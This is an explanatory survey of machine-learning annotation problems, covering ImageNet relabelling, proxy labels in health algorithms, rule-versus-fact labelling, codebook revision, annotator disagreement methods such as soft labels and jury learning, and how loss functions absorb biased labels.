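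The new labels showed that models had learned some of the dataset's quirks. Most photos of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that recognised every object and named one at random would match the official label "desktop computer" 30% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time, which suggests that they had learned to guess which word had been typed into the search engine.

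Another possible explanation is that the computer is often the most prominent object, so the models were right to choose it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tsipras and colleagues found that models matched the official label far more often than chance even in photos where people considered a different object the main one.

Beyer and colleagues also tried to repair the training data. They trained a strong model on nine tenths of the photos, used it to check the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had checked every photo. They then removed the photos whose labels the model disagreed with, about 10% of the total. After a long training run, a standard model scored 83.3% on the new validation labels when trained on the cleaned data and 81.6% when trained on the original data. When they also changed the loss function so that the model could name several objects in a photo,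 it scored 84.1%.

#### The 2026 relabelling

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough relabelling so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators in house and had them label the whole validation set from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photos needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet category.

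Earlier estimates of how many photos need several labels were much lower. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) put the figure at 15% to 21%. The 2026 team used the same photos but asked annotators a different question. At first it asked for every visible object, and annotators began to find things a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only by zooming in. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the rule to objects that a viewer notices straight away.

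This was one of many revisions. Volkov and colleagues had expected that they could use existing research on ImageNet's flaws to write reliable guidelines in advance, and that trained annotators who stayed in touch with one another would then label reliably. They report that both expectations were wrong. Annotators kept asking questions the guidelines did not answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team added special tags for toys, drawings and reflections, rewrote category definitions, and began a second pass over photos already labelled.

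The new labels raised the measured accuracy of some models much more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image model tuned on ImageNet's own training labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of any rise comes from the new scoring, which accepts any correct label. EVA-02 could have benefited from that too, but its score barely changed, so some of its original score probably came from reproducing mistakes in the old labels.

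The problems also spread to test sets that use new photos but keep ImageNet's categories. To estimate how far, the researchers selected photos on which GPT-5.4 and a very different model gave the same answer, since such answers are usually right. The official label contradicted the shared answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with 2% to 5% on the relabelled ImageNet. The researchers attribute the difference to wrong labels. This explanation is less certain for the test sets designed to fool models, because two models may well make the same mistake on them.

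### Labels that stand in for something else

In some projects the labels are accurate but record the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

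Using cost as a substitute for illness underestimates how sick Black patients are. Cost seems reasonable because sick people generally need more treatment, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. If two people have equally severe diabetes and one can rarely get to a clinic, that person's bills will be lower, so the program will give them a lower score and pass them over.

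Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. No annotator had made a mistake, and there may have been no annotators, since the costs came from records. Checking the figures would have found no errors, and more data of the same kind would have taught the program the same pattern more precisely.

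#### Facts and rule violations

The substitution can be much harder to spot. Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs. The obvious way to automate the rule is to ask annotators which dogs are large, train a model on their labels, and report every large dog as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that a model built this way is harsher than people are.

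The researchers invented four codes of conduct, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each code banned three features. For each code they collected 2,000 photos or texts, and 20 crowdworkers from each of two groups judged every item. The first group said whether each feature was present, without knowing about the code. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three. The second group read the code and said whether the item broke it.

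The factual questions produced more violations under every code, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew about the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present, so they may be less willing to call a dog large when the answer could get its owner into trouble.

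Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. To check whether the first group had lacked context, they told a third group that, for instance, the clothes were for an office or school, but the gap remained. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the facts before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong accusation is more likely than a wrong description to hurt someone.

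Models trained on the factual labels wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on direct judgements. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or throwing away at least half of the data. For online comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points from switching to a bigger model.

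The comparison favours direct judgements because the researchers used them as the correct answers in the test. Someone who wants a rule enforced to the letter might prefer the harsher model, and Balagopalan and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether people should settle the facts or the verdict first. Their rules were also invented, and crowdworkers did the judging instead of landlords or head teachers. The result still matters for content moderation, because the Wikipedia project's question, "Does the comment contain a personal attack?", is factual, and a site that deletes every comment marked "yes" may delete more than its own moderators would.

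### Testing and revising the criteria

If the question is at fault, a team should test it before paying for thousands of answers. The usual method is a pilot round, in which two or more people label the same small sample separately, compare their answers, and rewrite the guidelines wherever they disagreed because there was no clear rule. Then they label a fresh sample to see whether the new wording works.

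Volkov and colleagues used a version of this. Before labelling any group of related categories, annotators looked through the photos, wrote a working definition of each category, and settled doubtful points with the researchers. This helps with problems that a small sample can reveal, but many others turn up later, as the toy guns and mirrors did. Pilots can also take a long time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on tutoring sessions in which two experts met every week for six months to label transcripts, discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook.

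#### Splitting a category into separate criteria

A pilot shows that people disagree about a category, but not always why. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) propose breaking each category into yes-or-no criteria and testing each one separately.

Their example comes from commercial documents. Experts wanted to sort sentences by the reason each gives for buying a product. There were three kinds of reason (performance and efficiency, user experience and brand, obligation and safety) and a fourth category for sentences that give none. Each sentence could have only one label, and annotators kept disagreeing. The experts therefore wrote three criteria for each kind of reason, and annotators judged every sentence against all nine.

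The researchers first check whether annotators apply a criterion consistently. They look only at sentences where at least a set number of annotators, such as one, said yes. Otherwise a rare criterion would look reliable because everyone agrees that most sentences don't meet it. If the votes on the remaining sentences are often split evenly, the boundary is unclear or people see it differently.

They then check whether two criteria overlap:

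$$\text{overlap}(q \to q') = \frac{|\Omega_q \cap \Omega_{q'}|}{|\Omega_q|}$$

Here $\Omega_q$ is the set of sentences that enough annotators marked as meeting criterion $q$. The formula gives the share of those sentences that also meet criterion $q'$. Suppose 40 sentences mention a legal requirement, 120 mention a reduction in risk, and 36 mention both. The overlap is 36/40 = 0.9 from the first criterion to the second, but 36/120 = 0.3 in the other direction. Nearly every sentence that mentions a legal requirement also mentions a reduction in risk, so putting the two criteria in different categories is likely to cause problems.

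In the commercial documents, a few criteria caused most of the inconsistency. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any of the three kinds of reason fitted more than one, so even careful annotators could not have given them one clearly correct label. The team would have to add a rule for breaking ties, redraw the categories or allow several labels. The method doesn't show which of these to choose, or whether a criterion is badly worded or one on which people reasonably differ.

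#### Revising the codebook where models disagree

He and colleagues looked for a quicker way to find the weak points in a codebook. They took the earliest version of the tutoring codebook and had six large language models use it to label 6,595 utterances. Where the models disagreed strongly, the researchers suspected that the codebook was ambiguous or lacked a rule. They measured the disagreement on each utterance $u$ as

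$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the models that chose label $c$ and $n$ is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six choose the same label and 1 if they choose six different ones. An even split between two labels gives 1/2.58, or about 0.39.

Experts then gave their views on the disputed cases in one of several ways, and a language model turned those views into new rules. To compare the resulting codebooks, the researchers had language models label a test set with each one and counted how often the models' labels matched those the experts had agreed on.

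| How the codebook was revised | Match with experts |
|---|---|
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | 57.8% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules (best version) | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave their reasons | 64.9% |

The most successful method needed only a few hours of the experts' time, but their contribution was essential, since two automatic methods that did without it produced codebooks that worked worse than the original. Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the labels were wrong. The test measured how well language models follow a codebook, and one that works for them may not work for human annotators. If all six models misread a rule in the same way, their labels will agree and the method will miss the problem.

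### Why longer guidelines can fail too

Most of these remedies add rules, and guidelines can become too long to use. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people from companies and research institutes about labelling for driver assistance and self-driving cars. Some complained of vague guidelines. One could not tell which pedestrians counted as "relevant", and annotators had interpreted the word differently. Others complained that guidelines were too complicated. An expert at an annotation firm, who often revises clients' guidelines, said annotators "should not have to read 140 pages".

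That is one person's remark, and none of these studies compared long guidelines with short ones. Still, the worry is reasonable. Someone with a minute per image will not search a 140-page document for the right paragraph. They will rely on the rules they remember, and so return to the mental shortcuts the guidelines were supposed to prevent.

Adding detail also does nothing for cases that nobody foresaw. Another interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that it is impossible to write explicit guidelines for unknown situations. One project had not decided what to do about a pedestrian on a scooter. Another had used a list of categories from the United States that did not include trams, and longer definitions of cars and lorries would not have helped an annotator label one.

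Detailed rules can even make errors more systematic, because annotators who follow a precise but wrong definition all make the same mistake. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own project, where a wrong definition in the shared table affects every photo in its category.

Their approach avoided some of the burden of long guidelines. Annotators worked on one group of related categories at a time, so they had to remember only a few definitions, and they could ask about hard cases in a group chat. This probably works better than trying to write down every answer in advance, but it requires a small team in constant contact with the people who set the rules, which commercial annotators often don't have.

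### Who writes the criteria

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang argue that research on annotators' personal biases overlooks the people who decide what the labels mean. They spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. Clients' priorities largely determined how annotators interpreted the images, and the people involved mostly took the clients' categories for granted. On this view, a biased label often reflects a decision by people above the annotators, who have little power to question it.

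Saeeda and colleagues heard similar accounts from the car industry. A carmaker sets the requirements but may not share them directly with its suppliers, so the instructions can be incomplete or altered by the time annotators receive them. Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, and some said they could do better work if they did. One of the most frequent complaints was that there was no way to report problems during labelling, so the same mistakes continued.

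A client's control over the criteria is not necessarily bad. The client knows what the product has to do, and giving annotators more freedom would leave more room for their own biases. ImageNet's categories were also flawed, though academic researchers rather than commercial clients created them. It seems to matter more whether an annotator who notices a bad rule can get it changed.

Working conditions can make that less likely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of the workers who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers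 lack control over their work. Workers in this position have little time to read guidelines, let alone challenge them. Both groups are campaigning for better conditions, though, and a survey of this kind can't show how many wrong labels resulted from these conditions.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for the training data of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. Developers must manage the data properly, including how they are annotated and labelled. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so the maker of a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have to state that it was using cost to represent need. They must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps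 to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

Article 10 does not specify how long guidelines should be, how much time annotators should have, or whether anyone must listen to their objections. Its duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

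## The view that disagreement should be kept, not corrected

Some researchers think that many tasks have no single right answer, so insisting on one throws away real information, however good the annotators and guidelines are. The discarded labels usually come from outnumbered annotators, so the majority's outlook ends up in the data as if it were fact. These researchers would keep every annotator's label and let the model learn from the differences.

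### The case against a single right answer

In work on medical texts that Aroyo and Welty (2015) drew on for their argument in *Truth Is a Lie*, they showed annotators a sentence with two highlighted terms and asked how the sentence related them, with options such as "treats", "causes" and "side effect". In one sentence, patients who received a gadolinium agent showed signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "causes" and others chose "side effect". Both answers are reasonable, and most experts could not tell which relation it expressed.

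The amount of disagreement also indicated how clearly a sentence expressed a relation. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split over another sentence, about the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, because a reader has to infer what antibiotics do. A majority vote could give both sentences the same label, and a model trained on those labels could not learn that the first is a much clearer example.

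Experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and where they did agree, the crowd's most popular answer nearly always matched theirs. Experts were also more likely than the crowd to mark a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state.

Aroyo and Welty are just as critical of detailed guidelines. They accept that precise rules remove disagreement, but think they do so by making annotators give answers they don't believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital to escape the chaos counted as evidence that she was located there.

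Keeping disagreement requires many labels per item. In these experiments, the pattern of answers stabilised at about 15 annotators per sentence. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper on the same method, points out that most projects don't capture disagreement between annotators, because they hire too few of them or combine the labels by majority vote.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which is stronger than their examples require. A sentence about gadolinium can be ambiguous even though there is a fact about whether gadolinium causes the disease.

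Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that a majority vote makes sense for deciding whether a photo contains a bird, but less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" Plank calls plausible differences between labels human label variation, and distinguishes them from errors, such as those caused by inattention. In Plank's view, the word "disagreement" wrongly suggests that only one side can be right.

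### Training on the split

The simplest way to keep the variation is to train on soft labels. If six annotators out of ten call a comment a personal attack, the model's target is then 0.6 instead of the majority's 1. For a yes-or-no question, cross-entropy becomes

$$L(\hat{p}) = -\left[\,p \log \hat{p} + (1-p)\log(1-\hat{p})\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the target and $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability of "attack". With a target of 1 the second term disappears, and the loss keeps falling as $\hat{p}$ approaches 1. With a target of 0.6 both terms remain. The slope of the loss is then

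$$\frac{dL}{d\hat{p}} = -\frac{p}{\hat{p}} + \frac{1-p}{1-\hat{p}}$$

which is zero only when $\hat{p} = p$, so training pulls the prediction towards 0.6.

| Model's probability of "attack" | Loss with majority label (1) | Loss with soft label (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A model trained on the majority label is rewarded for near certainty about a comment that divided its readers, while one trained on the soft label is penalised for it. This makes no difference to a site that deletes every comment scored above 0.5, because both models would lead it to delete the comment. It matters if the site uses the probability itself, for example by sending every comment scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human moderator.

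In an early example from image recognition, cited by Plank, Joshua Peterson and colleagues in 2019 collected many people's answers for photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and trained models to match the spread of answers. They also tested models by how closely their probabilities matched that spread. In 2022, Plank reported that training directly on uncombined labels had shown more promise for images than for text, where there was little evidence. Most papers that introduced such methods still tested them against single labels.

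*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) tested soft labels on text. Three annotators marked which of eight emotions they found in each of 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and rated the intensity of each emotion. In a sentence where the old man thanks someone for being kind, all three annotators found trust, two found joy, and one found sadness and surprise. The paper's "hard" label counts an emotion as present if anyone chose it, so all four emotions get a 1. The soft label gives trust 1, joy 2/3, and sadness and surprise 1/3 each. A third version also weights each vote by intensity.

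They trained the same small language model on each version and measured its F1 and cross-entropy. F1 combines precision (the share of reported emotions that were right) with recall (the share of right emotions that the model reported). Cross-entropy measures how far the model's probabilities were from the annotators' soft labels, so lower is better.

| Training labels | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
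| Hard | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Soft | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Soft, weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

Soft labels gave clearly better probabilities and a slightly lower F1. The better probabilities are partly expected, because training on soft labels directly minimises this kind of cross-entropy. Ohman and Koufakou trained each model only once, so the small F1 differences could be chance. Their hard labels were also not majority votes, so the study doesn't compare soft labels with the usual practice.

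Researchers have not settled how to score a model when annotators give different answers. The 2025 round of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which teams work on the same data, explored two alternatives to cross-entropy. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each answer. If annotators split 0.6 to 0.4 and the model predicts 0.9 to 0.1, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the answers are, which suits rating scales. If every annotator chose 5, predicting a 4 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

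### Modelling each annotator

A soft label of 0.6 records what share of annotators said yes but not which ones. If the same four people always object to the same kind of comment, the soft label doesn't show that pattern. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by training a model to predict each annotator's label separately.

Their model begins with BERT, which turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a small output layer, called a head, that uses those numbers to predict what that annotator would say. Most annotators label only some of the posts, so the loss for post $i$ adds up only the heads that have a label to compare with:

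$$L_i = \sum_{j \in A_i} H(y_{ij}, \hat{y}_{ij})$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled the post, $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the prediction of that annotator's head, and $H$ is cross-entropy. All the heads share BERT, so each one benefits from posts that its own annotator never saw. If the user needs a single answer, a vote among the heads' predictions provides it.

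Delaying the vote has a practical advantage, because majority labels can contradict one another when different people label similar posts. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of joke an attack, and ten people chosen at random label each joke. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority label will be "attack" for only about 73% of the jokes. The model receives opposite labels for near-identical posts, even if every annotator is consistent.

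Davani and colleagues tested the method on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. The voting heads predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator gave only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts. It also took seven times as long as training the heads.

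On Reddit posts labelled for emotion by 82 annotators, the heads did better than the majority-trained model on two emotions and worse on four. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and some had no positive examples of an emotion, so the heads for these annotators had almost nothing to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads did better on four of the six emotions, though the margins were small compared with the variation between runs.

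*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels per person by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group instead of each individual. This approach outperformed both majority voting and individual-annotator models on several datasets, and it needs less training than a model for every annotator.

The heads were more clearly useful for estimating uncertainty. When their predictions differed on a post, the annotators had usually disagreed too, and an ordinary model's confidence was a poorer guide to that disagreement. On the Gab posts, the variance of the heads' votes (at most 0.25) averaged 0.05 when the final answer matched the annotators' majority label and 0.17 when it didn't. A site could therefore have a moderator review posts on which the heads' predictions differ.

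It is somewhat odd to judge these models by how well they predict the majority vote, since they were built to preserve other views. Davani and colleagues also scored the heads against individual annotators' labels, but had no comparable score for the majority-trained model.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Even when we know how each annotator would vote, someone has to choose whose vote should decide. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave that choice to whoever runs the system. They argue that majority voting also favours one group, whichever supplied the most annotators, but that nobody has to notice or defend that choice.

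In jury learning, the operator of a site describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then works through these steps:

1. It randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4.
3. It averages the twelve predictions to get the jury's verdict.
4. It repeats the process with many other juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict.

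If the juries often reach different verdicts, the operator knows that the result depends heavily on who was picked. The operator can also vary the jury by topic, such as by reserving more seats for women when the article is about women's rights. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

The model predicts an annotator's rating much as a film recommender predicts a viewer's, by combining the text of the comment with what it has learned about the annotator and the annotator's groups. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model, which makes one prediction per comment for all annotators. A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual identities was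 off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

The standard model's error also varied by group, averaging 0.83 points for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65. This supports the complaint that a single answer represents some people much better than others.

To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design one each, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifications, which is a large change for a site that handles millions of comments. This doesn't show that the new classifications were better, and improvement would be hard to show because the method is based on the view that no neutral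 standard exists.

An operator could also keep adjusting the jury until it gave the verdict they wanted. Gordon and colleagues accept that the method depends on a well-intentioned user. The jurors are only predictions of how real people would judge a comment, and those people never see it, so they cannot object if the model's prediction is wrong.

### When disagreement is just error

The main objection to all these methods is that some disagreement comes from mistakes. If six annotators call a comment an attack and four don't, the four may have a different view of what counts as an attack, or they may have stopped paying attention. The soft label is 0.6 either way, so a model trained on it learns from careless labels as if they were real differences of opinion.

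One of Ohman and Koufakou's three annotators marked emotions in only 184 of the 1,677 sentences. The sentences she chose were not the most emotional ones, and she had left similar gaps in other projects, so the researchers concluded that she hadn't fully engaged with the task. They treated her blanks as missing data. Counting them as "no emotion" would have added a dissenting vote to the soft labels for most of the book. On the sentences she did label, she agreed with the other two annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

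Aroyo and Welty suspect a worker of carelessness if the worker tends to disagree with the crowd and also fails to agree with any other worker. They leave out the least clear sentences first, so that nobody gets a bad score for an unlucky batch. They report that these checks are more than 90% effective. But a careful worker who is the only member of a minority in the pool could fail both checks, and the dataset would then lose the kind of view the method is meant to protect. Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an important problem that researchers have largely overlooked.

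*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that poorly protected workers often give the answer they think the client wants, because an unusual answer could cost them money. Some of the agreement in existing datasets may therefore reflect how companies pay annotators, though a review of published papers can't establish how much.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly test the objection that most disagreement would disappear if the guidelines were clear. For each of seven tasks, they ran a pilot round with ten professional annotators and revised the guidelines to settle whatever had confused them. Five annotators then labelled each of 1,500 items.

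Agreement still varied widely between tasks. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories but only 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgement about medical privacy. Clear guidelines evidently don't guarantee agreement, although another round of revision might have helped. Ke and colleagues think the remaining disagreement arises because the tasks are difficult, and they count a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five annotators gave it.

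### Asking for opinions or imposing one rule

Whether a difference between annotators is an error depends partly on what the project asked them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to annotation in natural language processing (NLP). In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, as in a survey. A researcher who studies how people perceive hate speech needs this kind. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a rule whether or not they agree with it, as a company needs them to do when it enforces a content policy.

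To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

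The third group's question sounded objective, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their personal opinions. A team that uses a brief definition may think it is applying a standard when it is really collecting a few people's opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets neither represent a range of opinion properly nor apply one rule consistently.

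Dataset creators who take the descriptive approach have to decide whose opinions they want, and may need dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to represent them. Those who take the prescriptive approach can treat disagreement as a sign that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, but whoever writes the guidelines can ignore minority views.

Under the prescriptive approach, dataset creators write down the belief behind the labels, which Röttger and colleagues see as a safeguard because outsiders can read it and object. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) extends this idea by having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. If a guideline turns out to be wrong, the team can find the labels that depended on it.

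### Testing whether a task has one truth or many

Röttger and colleagues leave the choice of approach to the dataset's creators. Chew and colleagues tried to find out from the labels whether a task behaves as if it had a single truth. They used VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and marked which made sense.

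These reviews supplied the correct answers for both versions of the researchers' model. In the consensus version, the correct label is the one with the most approval. In the version with personal truths, a label is wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected the explanation. Chew and colleagues compared ambiguous sentence pairs, for which reviewers had accepted more than one label, with the rest. The chances of error below follow from their estimates for a typical annotator and sentence pair.

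| Definition of error | Odds of error on ambiguous pairs, relative to others | Chance of error, other pairs | Chance of error, ambiguous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the consensus | 9.05 times | about 6% | about 35% |
| Rejected by its own author | 0.68 times | about 8% | about 6% |

Annotators therefore departed from the consensus much more often on ambiguous pairs, but took back slightly fewer of their labels. Most people who gave a minority answer to an ambiguous pair still believed it two months later, which would be surprising if those answers were slips of attention.

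Both results are partly due to how ambiguity is defined, though. A pair counts as ambiguous only if reviewers accepted at least two different labels for it, so someone has almost certainly departed from the consensus. The same requirement tends to exclude pairs where the minority label was a mistake, rejected by the person who gave it.

The researchers' other test avoids this problem by comparing the variation between items with the variation between annotators. If a task has one truth, some items should be much harder than others and annotators should behave alike, whereas if it has many, the differences should be mainly between annotators. When Chew and colleagues judged the labels by each annotator's own standard, the standard deviation was 1.19 log-odds between annotators and 0.05 between sentence pairs.

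Chew and colleagues also modelled which reviewers accepted whose labels. Reviewers differed in strictness, with a standard deviation of 1.08, and some were consistently more receptive to particular colleagues (0.48). They conclude that the task is closer to having many truths than one. But the sentence pairs differed almost as much as the reviewers did (0.97), as would be expected if there were a single truth, so the evidence is mixed. With only four annotators, one unusually strict person could also have a large effect. The researchers acknowledge that two people who accept each other's answers may share a mental shortcut instead of a point of view.

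Standing by an answer doesn't make it correct. If an annotator keeps marking a true claim about vitamin D as false, medical evidence can show that the answer is wrong. No similar evidence can show whether a joke is offensive, so a team that labels jokes has to decide whether to record people's opinions or enforce a rule.

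## The view that the fault lies in the training objective and unbalanced data

Once a team has its labels, it chooses a loss function and a mix of training examples. The loss function sets the penalty for each mistake, and the mix determines how much each kind of mistake adds to the total. Some researchers think these choices largely determine which flaws in the data end up harming people.

### The dispute over data and algorithms

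In June 2020, a program for sharpening blurry photos turned a blurry but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program's training photos mostly showed white people, and that the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on photos from Senegal.

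Many failures fit this explanation. The essay *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* gives the example of a voice recognition model trained mainly on audiobooks, which may understand standard speech well but struggle with accents.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that the harm a model does depends on its design as well as its data, and that changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive new data. Resampling or reweighting the data is also difficult, because a team has to know in advance which characteristic causes the bias and needs labels for that characteristic and every possible proxy for it.

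Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, agrees with Hooker and gives an example from the UK. After the 2020 A-level exams, which decide university places, were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given. It used every school's past exam results, which Stinson considers arguably less biased than teachers' grades. But it limited pupils to the kinds of grades their school had achieved before, so a brilliant pupil at a school that had never had an A* could not get one, and more exam results would not have solved this problem.

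A model trained on biased data can favour the group that suffered the bias. Suppose a prejudiced lender accepts only the strongest applicants from one group. The lender's records will show that group repaying unusually well, so a model trained on those records may prefer its members. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a mathematical model in which the more prejudiced the decision-maker is, the more the algorithm favours the disadvantaged group. The result holds only if the decision-maker has information that the data leave out, and the data include outcomes only for the people selected.

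The lender's prejudice affected who was included in the data, but the repayment records were accurate. When prejudice affects the labels themselves, a model trained with an ordinary loss function learns that prejudice.

### How a standard loss learns a biased label

Suppose annotators read medical records and label each patient "ill" or "healthy". They never call a healthy person ill, but they miss 40% of the ill women and 10% of the ill men. These rates are invented, but Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, note that women often receive less accurate diagnoses than men. If the errors depend only on a patient's group and true condition, the chance that a patient's label is "ill" is

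$$q = (1-\epsilon_z^{+})\,p + \epsilon_z^{-}\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true probability that a patient with this record is ill, $\epsilon_z^{+}$ is the share of ill people in group $z$ whom annotators label healthy, and $\epsilon_z^{-}$ is the share of healthy people whom they label ill.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts $q$, for the same reason that a soft label of 0.6 pulls a prediction towards 0.6. Take a woman and a man who each have a 70% chance of being ill:

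| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of illness | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of ill patients labelled ill | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability the model learns | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Further tests, if the threshold is 0.5 | No | Yes |

A man gets the tests once his true probability passes 0.56, but a woman gets them only once hers passes 0.83. Collecting more records would only bring the model's prediction for the woman closer to 0.42.

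The harm depends on the model being able to tell women from men. With equal numbers of each and no clue to a patient's sex, it would learn the average, 0.525, and both patients would get the tests. Deleting the "sex" column rarely removes every clue, because height, medication and blood results reveal much the same information. *Bias in the Machine?* makes the general point that AI systems may infer such proxies and act on them even when a team has handled the sensitive characteristics carefully.

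### When one answer is rare

A model can also do badly when every label is correct, for example because the classes are imbalanced. If 1% of cases are positive, roughly the share of attacks among Wikipedia comments, a model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but finds none of the positive cases.

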